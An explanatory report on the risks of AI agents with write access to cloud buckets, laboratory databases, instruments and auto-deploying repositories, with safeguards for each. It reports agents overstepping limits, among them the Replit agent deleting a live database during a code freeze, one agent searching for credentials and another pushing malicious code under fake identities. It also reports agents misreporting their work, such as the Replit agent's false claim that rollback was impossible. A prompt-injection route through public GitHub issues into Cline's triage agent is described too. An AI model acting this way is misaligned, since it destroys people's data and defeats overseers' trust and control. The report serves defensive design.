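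An agent can also cost a group money without damaging any data. Amazon charges for each version of a file as if it were a separate file, and notes that a program that overwrites a file every minute for a week creates over ten thousand versions. If an agent left such a program running on a 5 GB file, the bucket would hold about 50 TB of versions after a week. At an assumed price of $25 per TB, storing them would cost about $1,260 a month until someone removed them. Without versioning, the bucket would hold only the latest 5 GB.

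A rule that deletes old versions after a set period limits this cost, but the group must then notice any mistake within that period. It makes sense to set different periods for different prefixes, such as a week for an agent's temporary output and a year or more for reference data. An agent with permission to set compliance locks could lock 50 TB of useless files for five years, and the group would have to pay for them throughout or close its account.

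Cloud services can run a small program whenever a bucket changes, and AWS warns that a badly written program can trigger itself endlessly and run up charges. For example, an agent might set up a program that compresses every new file and saves the result in the same bucket, where each compressed file triggers the program again.

Cloud companies usually charge for data that leaves their network. If an agent downloads a 20 TB dataset to a university cluster for each of ten attempts, it transfers 200 TB, which would cost $18,000 at an assumed $90 per TB. Removing the agent's write access would not prevent this, because a read-only agent can make the same downloads. It would be cheaper to run the analysis in the cloud where the data is stored, or to download the dataset once and keep it.

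On a cluster, an agent's spending stops when the group's allocation runs out, but a cloud account usually has no such limit and keeps charging. An alert set at a fixed amount notifies the group but doesn't stop the agent, so someone has to be available to act on it.

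## Laboratory databases and instruments

A laboratory database records what each sample is, where it came from, which protocol researchers followed and what the instruments measured. Many laboratories keep these records in a laboratory information management system, which tracks samples through a series of tests, or in an electronic notebook, where researchers write up experiments and attach results. The links between records matter as much as the values. If an agent links a correct measurement to the wrong sample, each record still looks fine on its own.

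People notice a missing table quickly, so the greater danger is a wrong value that looks plausible. In the bucket example, the group could restore the station heights and rerun its pipelines. But laboratories often can't repeat a measurement, because the test used up the blood sample or the patient has since recovered.

### Converting 300 values twice

In this invented example, a group has 12,000 vitamin D measurements from stored blood samples, one per patient. It asks an agent to convert them from nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) to nanomoles per litre (nmol/L), which means multiplying by about 2.5. The unit column says ng/mL in every row, but last year a student converted one batch of 300 values and forgot to change the label. The agent runs one command:

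`UPDATE vitamin_d SET value = value * 2.5, unit = 'nmol/L' WHERE unit = 'ng/mL'`

The database returns a count of 12,000 updated rows, and 300 values are now 2.5 times too high. A patient whose true level is 60 nmol/L is now recorded as having 150, which is high but possible for someone who takes supplements. A person could easily have run the same command, though a long-standing member of the group might have remembered the student's work.

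The researchers then test whether a new supplement raises vitamin D. Of the 12,000 patients, 3,000 took it and 9,000 did not. Suppose it has no effect, so both groups truly average 60 nmol/L. If the 300 bad rows all belong to patients who took the supplement, that group's recorded average rises to 69, and the supplement appears to raise vitamin D by 15%. If patients' true levels have a standard deviation of 25, the difference is about 11 standard errors, and a statistical test would almost rule out chance. If the bad rows made up the same share of each group, both averages would rise by 2.25 and the comparison would still correctly show no effect.

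Databases offer several safeguards against bad updates, but none of the five below would have stopped this one.

| Safeguard | What it does | Effect on the double conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Makes a set of changes take effect together or not at all | Misses it, because every row updates without a failure |
| Constraint | Rejects values that break a fixed rule | An upper limit of 400 nmol/L misses nearly all 300 values |
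| Row-count limit | Stops a command that changes more rows than expected | Misses it, because the group expected 12,000 changes |
| Audit trail | Records each old and new value, who changed it and when | Doesn't stop it, but can identify the 300 rows later |
| Point-in-time recovery | Rebuilds the database as it was at a chosen moment | Brings back the earlier values, with the student's wrong labels |

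Each safeguard would have caught a slightly different mistake. If the agent had converted the rows one at a time and crashed after 5,000, a transaction would have undone the partial conversion. A row-count limit would have caught a missing `WHERE` clause if the table also held measurements in other units. Constraints work better when the conversion factor is large. Converting blood glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L means dividing by 18, so a second conversion turns a normal value of 5 into about 0.3, which a sensible lower limit would reject.

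Point-in-time recovery relies on a full copy of the database and a log of every later change, which the software replays up to the chosen moment. If the group discovers the error after six months, rewinding the live database would discard six months of real work. Someone would instead have to rebuild the old version on a separate server and copy the values back, and would still have to find the 300 mislabelled rows. The audit trail can identify those rows only if it was already running when the student made the first conversion.

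Comparing the averages by batch would have been more useful than any of these. Before the update, the student's batch averaged 60 and the others 24, all supposedly in ng/mL, a difference that would have shown anyone who looked that something was wrong.

The group could also have avoided overwriting anything by keeping each value and unit as the laboratory first recorded them and having the database calculate converted values on request. The mislabelled rows would still have produced wrong results at first, but correcting 300 labels would have fixed them all.

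### The Replit deletion

In an early public case in July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted an application's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building the application with the agent and had declared the freeze.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin says the rollback worked, and Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding from scratch or overwritten the saved state. After a loss, it is safer to ask the database's administrator or provider what can be recovered than to ask the agent.

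Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. The separation is probably the most important change, because an agent working on the development copy can then ignore an instruction without destroying live data.

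Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can produce a convincing explanation without any record of the cause.

### How models corrupt documents over many edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well 19 models preserve documents through a long series of edits. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography and accounting, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. The researchers ran ten pairs in a row (20 edits) and scored how closely the final document matched the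 original.

On average, the models lost about half of the content, though the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost about a quarter. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but changed it, which is harder to notice.

The damage was also uneven, with about 80% of it coming from round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100. GPT 5.4 had a drop that large in 14% of runs by the second edit and in 55% by the twentieth, so a researcher who finds the first few edits perfect has learned little about the later ones.

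These figures probably exaggerate the danger to numbers in a database. A model that rewrites a whole document can alter any line of it, whereas an `UPDATE` command changes only the rows and columns it specifies. The study also left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and unit conversion is usually one of these. The models did much better with code, and 17 of the 19 preserved Python files without loss. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and scores had risen quickly, from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months.

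The results apply more directly to notebook entries, protocols and sample descriptions, because an agent often rewrites these in full. Tools for editing files and running code did not help. With them, GPT 5.4's score fell to 68.3%, although the researchers used a basic harness and a better one might have helped. A group can reduce the risk by having the agent change one field at a time and comparing the text before and after each edit.

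### Testing agents on live databases

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, who develop a database tool, tested agents on nine database systems. They created records for a fictional shop, marked every 50th record as protected and gave the agents ordinary tasks with hidden hazards, such as freeing disk space. The agents ran on small open models, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

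When agents had the access that each system's quickstart guide provides, the share of trials in which they permanently destroyed protected records ranged from 0 of 432 on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra avoided these losses because it saves a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders stored beside the original table. Agents can also destroy backups on a larger scale. One deleted the live database of the company PocketOS along with the backups stored on the same volume.

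In another task, a nightly report kept failing because five orders had negative totals, and the agent had to make it work again. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted live orders without touching any protected record, so the study's main measure of damage did not count these deletions. A research agent could similarly delete failed measurements or outliers that stop an analysis from running, and the analysis would then finish normally on the wrong data.

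The agents' own reports were unreliable. In at least 149 of the 739 trials with damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, usually because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database before and after the agent's work.

They also ran 22 scripted mistakes, with no AI model involved, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. These results don't depend on the quality of any model:

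- Restricted accounts, set up as the database makers advise, stopped all 12 mistakes that deleted a table or a similar object. They stopped none of the 6 that overwrote values in bulk, because the accounts had permission to change values.
- A filter for dangerous commands stopped all 6 bulk overwrites, partly because it rejected updates without a `WHERE` clause. The same people wrote the filter and the mistakes, so this is weak evidence that it would stop others. The unit conversion had a `WHERE` clause and would have passed that rule.
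- Cancelling a transaction restored deleted rows on all four systems. It restored a deleted table only on PostgreSQL and SQLite, because MySQL and MariaDB commit the transaction automatically before they delete a table.
- The makers' minimum backup setup restored every protected record. This was an easy test, since nobody had done any legitimate work after the backup.

A group should check its database settings before relying on recovery. By default, PostgreSQL does not archive its log of changes and MariaDB does not keep the log it would need for recovery, but MySQL does keep one. SQLite has no log to replay, so restoring a copy of the file also discards everything people have entered since the copy was made.

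When agents did live work, restricted accounts on PostgreSQL and MySQL prevented them from emptying a table with one command. But in the free-space task, the agent then deleted rows from the same table with an ordinary `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

### Narrower ways to grant write access

An account that can change any row has more access than most laboratory tasks need. If the agent only has to answer questions, it can query a read-only copy of the database. Its mistakes then can't change the records, and a slow query won't hold up people who are entering results. The copy may be a few minutes or a day old, depending on how often the group updates it. A continuously updated copy is no substitute for a backup because, like a synchronised folder, it also reproduces mistaken changes and deletions.

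An agent that records new results can write to an append-only table, where it may add rows but not change or delete existing ones. To correct a value, it adds a new row that refers to the old one, and the database shows readers the latest version. In the vitamin D example, the 300 wrong values would still reach the analysis, but the old values would remain in the table. The agent's account must not own the table, since an owner can usually restore its own permission to delete.

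For routine corrections, a group can write a stored procedure, a small program inside the database that makes one kind of change. The agent can run the procedure but cannot access the tables directly. A procedure for converting units could require a batch number, refuse batches already converted, and save the old values. Refusing converted batches depends on a reliable record of earlier conversions, which the student did not leave. Someone also has to write and test each procedure, so this approach suits weekly changes better than a one-off clean-up.

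A database branch, a separate copy where the agent can make any change, suits a one-off clean-up better. A person reviews the differences and then merges them into the live database. Some systems can merge the changed rows directly. With others, the reviewer reruns the agent's script on the live data, which may have changed since the agent made its copy. Recording which rows the script changed on the branch lets the reviewer check that it changes the same ones on the live data.

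Nobody will read 12,000 changed rows carefully, so the reviewer needs a summary. For the unit conversion, it should list the number of changes in each batch, along with the batch's range and average before and after. The student's batch would then stand out, with an average of 150 beside batches averaging 60. A random sample of 20 rows would have about a 60% chance of missing all 300 bad rows.

### Audit-trail rules in regulated laboratories

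Some laboratories have to keep an audit trail by law. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets conditions for electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, including many records from drug manufacturing and clinical trials. The current text, in the government's online eCFR, requires organisations to validate their systems, limit access to authorised people and use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. The trail has to cover every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier information. This wording was already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003).

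An agent that overwrites a value without leaving the old one visible would therefore break the rule. If the agent uses a researcher's login, the audit trail will attribute the agent's changes to the researcher. Giving each agent its own account lets a reviewer distinguish its changes from the researcher's. That account should not have permission to edit the audit trail or turn it off.

Annex 11 of the European Union's manufacturing rules for medicines covers computerised systems. Under the version in force since 2011, manufacturers should use a risk assessment to decide whether a system should automatically record all relevant changes and deletions. They must also document the reason for each change. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered a revision of Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI.

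Draft Annex 22 would bar language models and other generative AI from critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban and wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use. If the final version keeps the ban, manufacturers probably won't be able to let a language-model agent change the test results they rely on to release a medicine, even with a complete audit trail.

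An audit trail and approval of each entry can both miss a wrong value. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes a manufacturer that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings, they found that one site, which did packaging, had never received a "high". The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile" that did not appear in the packaging site's reports. University laboratories are mostly outside these rules, but they could adopt the practice of reviewing agents' entries in bulk every few months.

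### When a write moves matter

Agents can also control laboratory instruments through APIs. A write to an instrument may heat a vessel or dispense a liquid. No backup can restore a sample that the instrument has used, so r in the formula for expected loss is zero for that sample.

Retrying a command can do harm on a laboratory instrument, even though saving a file twice usually doesn't. Suppose a tube holds 200 microlitres of a patient's plasma and a test needs 50. The agent sends the command to dispense, receives no reply and sends it again. If the first command worked, the test now contains twice as much plasma as it should, and half of the patient's sample is gone. Two more retries would empty the tube. The instrument's controller can prevent this if each command has a unique number, a retry reuses that number, and the controller never carries out the same number twice.

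In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (2025), Mandal, Soni and colleagues tested agents on a real atomic force microscope, which measures a surface by moving a sharp tip across it. They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 tasks and ran each task three times. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 65% of tasks.

GPT-4o failed to follow its instructions in 5.7% of all attempts. In one of these failures, the researchers had asked it only to change the cantilever, the small arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. Mandal and colleagues call these departures from instructions "sleepwalking". They found it in other models too, and note that the final result was sometimes still correct. A group that checks only the results could therefore miss behaviour that might later damage the microscope.

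The researchers reserved critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, for trained people by removing those operations from the documentation the agent could read. An agent is less likely to use a command it doesn't know, but removing the documentation doesn't disable the command. GPT-6 Astra's unexpected route into a workspace's database, described earlier, suggests that capable agents may find such commands anyway. Blocking them in the instrument's controller would be safer.

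More recent agents can do some delicate work on their own. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes agents preparing the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that images surfaces in atomic detail. In two runs, the agents needed no human help after the first prompt to produce a tip ready for measurements. When conditions were unexpected, they sometimes adapted and sometimes failed to identify the underlying problem. An agent that hasn't identified the problem doesn't know what state the equipment is in, so trying another command is risky.

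### Setting limits on instruments

The simplest limit is a range check. In *EAA* (2026), a system for running materials experiments, the tools that control the instruments check values such as motor positions. If a value is out of range, the tool returns an error and the agent has to revise its request. EAA's Python and shell tools require human approval by default and can run in a container. Without these precautions, an agent that can run any code might bypass the range check by sending commands directly to the motor.

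A command can keep every setting within its allowed range and still be dangerous. A motor position may be safe until someone mounts a taller sample, and two harmless liquids may react when an agent mixes them. *Safe-SDL* (2026) uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a model's skill with language and its understanding of the physical world. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) addresses this gap by checking each procedure in a simulation of the laboratory before it runs. The checks cover container volumes, clearances between moving parts, stirring speeds and incompatible chemicals. They depend on the simulation matching the real laboratory, so an unrecorded change to the equipment could allow an unsafe procedure to pass.

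AI can help turn laboratories' existing written safety rules into automatic checks. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate such rules into conditions that a computer can test while an agent works. In their experiments, the checks reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. About 60% of the unsafe events remained, which is far too many for a laboratory to rely on these checks alone where a mistake could injure someone.

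Another option is to deny the agent direct control of the equipment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the agent chooses which measurements to make and interprets the results, but only within limits that people have approved for the series of experiments. Separate laboratory software runs the instruments and keeps the experimental records. An agent can still waste samples by choosing poor measurements, so the limits should cap how much of each sample it may use.

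Protection against fire, toxic gas or injury should also work when the software fails. A separate thermostat cuts the power to an overheating vessel whether the command came from an agent, a faulty script or a person who mistyped a number.

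## Repositories that deploy automatically

A code repository stores a project's files and their history. Researchers use a command called a push to send their changes to the shared copy, where finished work goes onto the main branch, the version everyone treats as current. In many repositories a push changes only text, but in others it also starts a deployment pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and publishes the code. An agent that can push to the main branch of such a repository can change a public website or software on strangers' computers without further permission.

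### From a push to a release

On GitHub, a widely used service for hosting repositories, pipelines are called workflows. A workflow is a text file in the repository that lists commands and the events that start them. Suppose a group maintains a Python package for averaging air-quality readings, and its workflow publishes every change to the main branch:

1. The agent pushes a change.
2. GitHub starts a runner, a temporary virtual machine, which downloads the repository.
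3. The runner follows the workflow file. It installs other packages, runs the tests and builds the new version, and in doing so it runs whatever code the agent has just written.
4. The runner uploads the new version to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. To do this it uses a secret, a credential that GitHub stores for the pipeline.
5. Other laboratories' computers install the new version the next time they update.

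Other pipelines finish by replacing a website, uploading a container, or creating and deleting servers and databases in a cloud account.

The agent has permission only to edit text, but at step 3 that text runs as a program on a machine that may hold the pipeline's credentials. GitHub describes such tools as "remote code execution as a service". According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file names it. This gives little protection against someone who can edit the file, and GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. A group should therefore assume that an agent with push permission has all of those credentials. The possible damage extends to a package if one of them is a token that can publish it, and to a whole cloud account if one is an administrator's key.

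A mistake by the agent can misuse these credentials as easily as an attack can. If a website's pipeline clears a storage folder before each upload, and the agent gets the folder's name wrong, the pipeline will clear the wrong folder using permissions the agent doesn't have.

### The same mistake in three repositories

Suppose the agent rewrites the averaging function to count missing readings as zeros, which makes the air look cleaner than it is. Three groups use this function, and each gives its agent the same permission to push. All the numbers here are invented.

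- **A private analysis repository** has no pipeline. The mistake puts 20 hours of one researcher's work at risk. Reverting the commit, which means adding a new commit that undoes it, saves 19 of them.
- **A public dashboard** rebuilds on each push. Reverting repairs the page within minutes, but a city official has already copied the figures into a briefing. Tracing and correcting the copies takes another 40 hours.
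- **A software package** reaches 50 laboratories that install updates automatically. Each spends 30 hours working out which results are wrong and rerunning them.

| Repository | L | Hours a revert saves | r | Hours lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private analysis | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Public dashboard | 60 | 19 | 0.32 | 41 |
| Software package | 1,520 | 19 | 0.01 | 1,501 |

Reverting saves the same 19 hours each time, but r falls because L now includes losses outside the repository, where a revert has no effect. For the expected losses to match, harmful pushes to the package would have to be about 1,500 times rarer than harmful pushes to the private repository. The maintainers bear very little of the package's loss, so their own experience will make the arrangement look safer than it is.

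Write access adds risk here mainly because an agent's changes are published without anyone deciding to publish them. If a read-only agent proposed the same faulty function, it could still be released, but a person would have to release it. A person might release a new version once a month, after some checking, whereas an agent that pushes 20 times a day to this pipeline can publish 20 versions a day.

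### Why nobody can recall a release

Reverting a faulty commit changes the repository but leaves the published version on PyPI. Maintainers can "yank" that version, and PyPI's *Yanking* explains that installers then ignore it unless someone asks for exactly that version. Careful laboratories often ask for exact versions so that others can reproduce their results, and they will keep getting the faulty one.

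Deleting the release stops new downloads from PyPI, but copies already installed keep working. The maintainers can't upload a corrected file under the same name, because PyPI has refused previously used filenames since 2015 (Stufft, 2015, *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*). A correction needs a new version number, and it helps only those who install it.

A bad release can spread quickly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to language models. People and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took whatever version was latest.

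A laboratory can protect its own builds with a lock file, which records the exact version and a checksum of every package it uses. FutureSearch points out that the lock file doesn't protect people who install a package the laboratory publishes. If that package accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, they get the latest one. By FutureSearch's count, 88% of the packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a compromised version.

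A release that exposes confidential data cannot be undone. If an agent accidentally includes a file of patient records in a package or website, removing the file does not delete the copies people have made. In a public repository, the records also stay in the Git history after a revert.

### How a public issue led to a compromised release

Cline is a coding agent whose command-line version developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account of how an outsider published a version of the package.

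In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted new issues (public bug reports and requests) on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Claude could run shell commands and edit issues, but it had no permission to change the code.

However, the agent's workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline each night. A cache holds files that workflows save and reuse to avoid repeating work. An attacker could use instructions hidden in an issue to make the agent run commands that planted files in the cache. The nightly workflow would then load those files on a machine with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

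The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked listed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity, a company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version by then, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

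The harm was small only because the intruder chose to add something harmless. The same token would have worked for malware. Much of the failure was ordinary bad security, since Cline ignored a warning for over five weeks and then botched the repair. The agent contributed by turning text that any stranger could write into commands on Cline's systems. Rizwan compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

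Anyone checking the agent's permissions would have seen read-only access to the code and probably approved it. To find the danger, they would also have had to check what the agent's machine shared with the release workflow. GitHub closed this route in June 2026 by making the shared cache read-only for workflows that untrusted people can trigger.

Cline now uses trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from one approved workflow. This would have made the February release much harder, because there would have been no lasting token to steal or forget to delete. Trusted publishing doesn't check the code, though, so it would still publish a mistake that an agent had pushed to the main branch.

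Agents can also submit code to repositories unrelated to their users. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.

### How an infrastructure command deleted a course platform

A careful deployment pipeline gives little protection if the agent can also change the live system directly. Claude Code erased Alexey Grigorev's course platform in February 2026. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains that a push updated a development version and that promoting it to the live platform was a manual step. But the agent was running on Grigorev's laptop with access to the cloud account, so it could change the live platform without pushing anything.

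The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a description in text files. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it manages. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what happened:

1. Grigorev added a new website to the course platform's Terraform project, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised keeping the two separate.
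2. The state file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing platform as missing and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates.
3. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the Terraform files over from the old computer. Claude unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live platform.
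4. Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev saw this and let it run.

The command deleted the platform's servers, network and database, along with the automatic backups. The database held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

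Approving the Terraform command by name was useless, because what it deleted depended on which state file was in place. But Terraform can print a plan of what it will delete, and that plan would have included the live database. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands personally.

Some groups have a pipeline that applies Terraform changes on every push, so deleting a few lines of text can delete the database those lines describe. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS setting is more useful against this kind of edit because Terraform's protection is a line in the database's description, and an agent that removes the whole description also removes the protection.

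### Separating the edit from the release

A group can put a separate permission at each step between an agent's edit and the public result.

| Control | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-only branch | Direct changes to the main branch | A pipeline may run the branch's code before anyone reviews it |
| Protected main branch | Pushes that skip the required checks, and deletion of the branch | Someone merges a bad change that passes the checks |
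| Required review | Changes that no second person has accepted | The reviewer misses the error |
| No permission to edit workflow files | New pipeline steps and requests for more secrets | The agent edits a script that the pipeline already runs |
| Deployment approval | Publication, and use of the deployment's secrets, before a person agrees | The approver doesn't look at what will go out |
| Read-only agent with a separate write job | Direct writes by the agent | The agent proposes a plausible mistake |

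GitHub applies several of these safeguards to its Copilot cloud agent. The agent can push to only one branch, usually a new one made for the task, and it can't approve or merge its own work. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either. By default, workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed it and approved the run. Without that last rule, untested code might still run with the pipeline's secrets, even though the separate branch would keep mistakes out of the main version.

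These rules are awkward for a researcher working alone. If the repository requires an approval, nobody else is there to approve the changes the researcher requests. Cost can also be an obstacle, since GitHub's *Managing protected branches* says that branch protection is free for public repositories but requires a paid plan for private ones. Groups that require review should also turn on GitHub's option to cancel an approval when new commits arrive. Otherwise an agent could add code after the reviewer has finished reading.

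Workflow files need their own protection because GitHub has normally run a workflow from the version of the file in the commit that triggered it (GitHub, 2026). An agent's edit to the file can therefore take effect on a branch, before any merge. GitHub can deny a token permission to change these files, but if the workflow runs `python build.py`, the agent can edit `build.py` instead. It is safer to run unreviewed code in a job that has no secrets and to publish from a different job.

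In June 2026, GitHub previewed rules that let administrators decide who may start workflows. By default, everyone with write access can. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reported in August that the rules were still in preview. GitHub (2026) has also announced plans to tie each secret to particular workflows, so that a modified workflow would not receive it.

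For a package, deployment approval is probably the most valuable control, because it comes just before release, which nobody can reverse. GitHub can withhold a deployment's secrets from a job until named people approve. On npm, maintainers can choose staged publishing, which became generally available in May 2026. A new version waits in a queue until a maintainer confirms it with a second form of authentication, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). With staged publishing in force, an attacker with a stolen automation token like Cline's could have queued a version but not released it. Maintainers now cannot approve a version until a malware scan has finished, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes, but malware scans aren't designed to catch errors such as a wrongly calculated average.

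### Letting a read-only agent propose writes

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside pipelines, takes the separation furthest. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says that its designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages:

1. The agent works in a container with read-only access to GitHub. It cannot see the write credentials or even the key for its own language model, which a separate program holds. When it wants to change something, it writes a request to a file.
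2. After the agent has finished, fixed rules filter the requests. They can allow only certain kinds of change, limit the agent to three proposed code changes per run, and remove passwords and unwanted links.
3. A second AI agent, with no write permission, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
4. A separate job carries out the remaining requests, with only the permission each one needs. A job that posts comments, for example, can't change code.

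An attacker would gain much less from hijacking an agent that sorts issues under this system than from hijacking Cline's. Hidden instructions could still trick it into requesting a silly label or a rude comment, but it would have no credentials to do anything worse. Research groups can copy the basic design without GitHub's system by having the agent save a proposed change as a file and giving a short, fixed script permission to apply it.

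The checks at steps 2 and 3 are much better at catching attacks than scientific errors. A change that counts missing readings as zeros would pass because it contains no password or malicious code. By default, the checking agent also uses the same AI engine as the working agent, so it may miss the same errors. GitHub adds that the staged design doesn't protect against permissions that someone set too broadly.

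### When agents write most of the code

Most of these controls require a person to read each change, and there may soon be far too many changes to read. Suppose a group's agents propose 15 changes a day, averaging 300 lines each. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need nine hours a day to read them all. The reviewer will either delay everyone's work or start approving changes without reading them, in which case required review still adds a delay but makes the repository very little safer.

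Groups already face pressure to drop these checks. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that runs workflows on the agent's code without human approval, because waiting for approval slowed the work. Workflows still wait for approval by default. Grigorev, who works alone, told Rootly that pushing a change and then approving it personally would be overkill.

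Tired reviewers can't be relied on to read every line, so a group shouldn't make line-by-line review its only protection for a repository that publishes automatically. Several other controls don't depend on the reviewer's attention. An agent without access to the publishing credential can't publish, and a limit of three proposals per run holds even if nobody reads the proposals.

People can also review releases instead of individual changes. The air-quality group could let agents merge work into a development branch all month, then take half a day to check one release. The most useful check would be to run the old and new versions on the same readings and compare the averages. If the new averages are lower wherever readings are missing, reviewers can spot the mistake without reading the code. The readings and expected results need to be stored where the agent can't edit them, or it may "fix"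 a failing comparison by changing the expected answer. Reviewing by release makes users wait longer for improvements, so urgent corrections need a faster route.

The laboratories that install the package can add their own delay. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore very recent releases, such as those less than three days old. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has by default waited three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes. A three-day wait would have protected a laboratory from the LiteLLM malware and the altered Cline, which were available for only hours. It would do much less against the faulty averaging function, which could easily go unnoticed for three months.

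## Credentials and the limits of what they can damage

Outside its own machine, an agent can usually damage only what some credential lets it change, so a group can limit its losses in advance by choosing credentials carefully. The agent that emptied a developer's S3 bucket used live credentials stored on the same computer, and the intruder who altered Cline needed only one token. A sensible principle is to give an agent a credential only if you can list the worst damage that credential allows and accept that loss.

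Working out the worst an agent could do with a credential means listing every harmful action the credential permits, including indirect ones such as fetching a second credential. Backups reduce the loss only if the agent can't delete them with the same credential. The people who would bear the loss should be the ones who decide whether to accept it, so a researcher can risk a week of their own results but not a colleague's dataset.

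An agent may search for credentials, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so leaving a credential where an agent can find it counts as giving the agent that credential.

The principle is cautious because it depends on L and r in the formula for expected loss but not on p, so it treats a one-in-a-million accident like a probable one. But p is the hardest of these numbers to measure, as the rule of three showed, whereas a group can often work out in an afternoon what a token permits.

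### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Limiting the damage a credential can do builds on the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines this as giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. They add that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

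Least privilege alone can allow a disaster, because some jobs need dangerous permissions. An agent that clears out old backups needs permission to delete backups, so it would be allowed that permission under least privilege. Under the bounded-damage principle, the group would grant it only if they could accept losing every backup the agent could delete. Otherwise, they would have to redesign the job or give it to a person.

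*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that misused a permission it held for a good reason. The compiler ran in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

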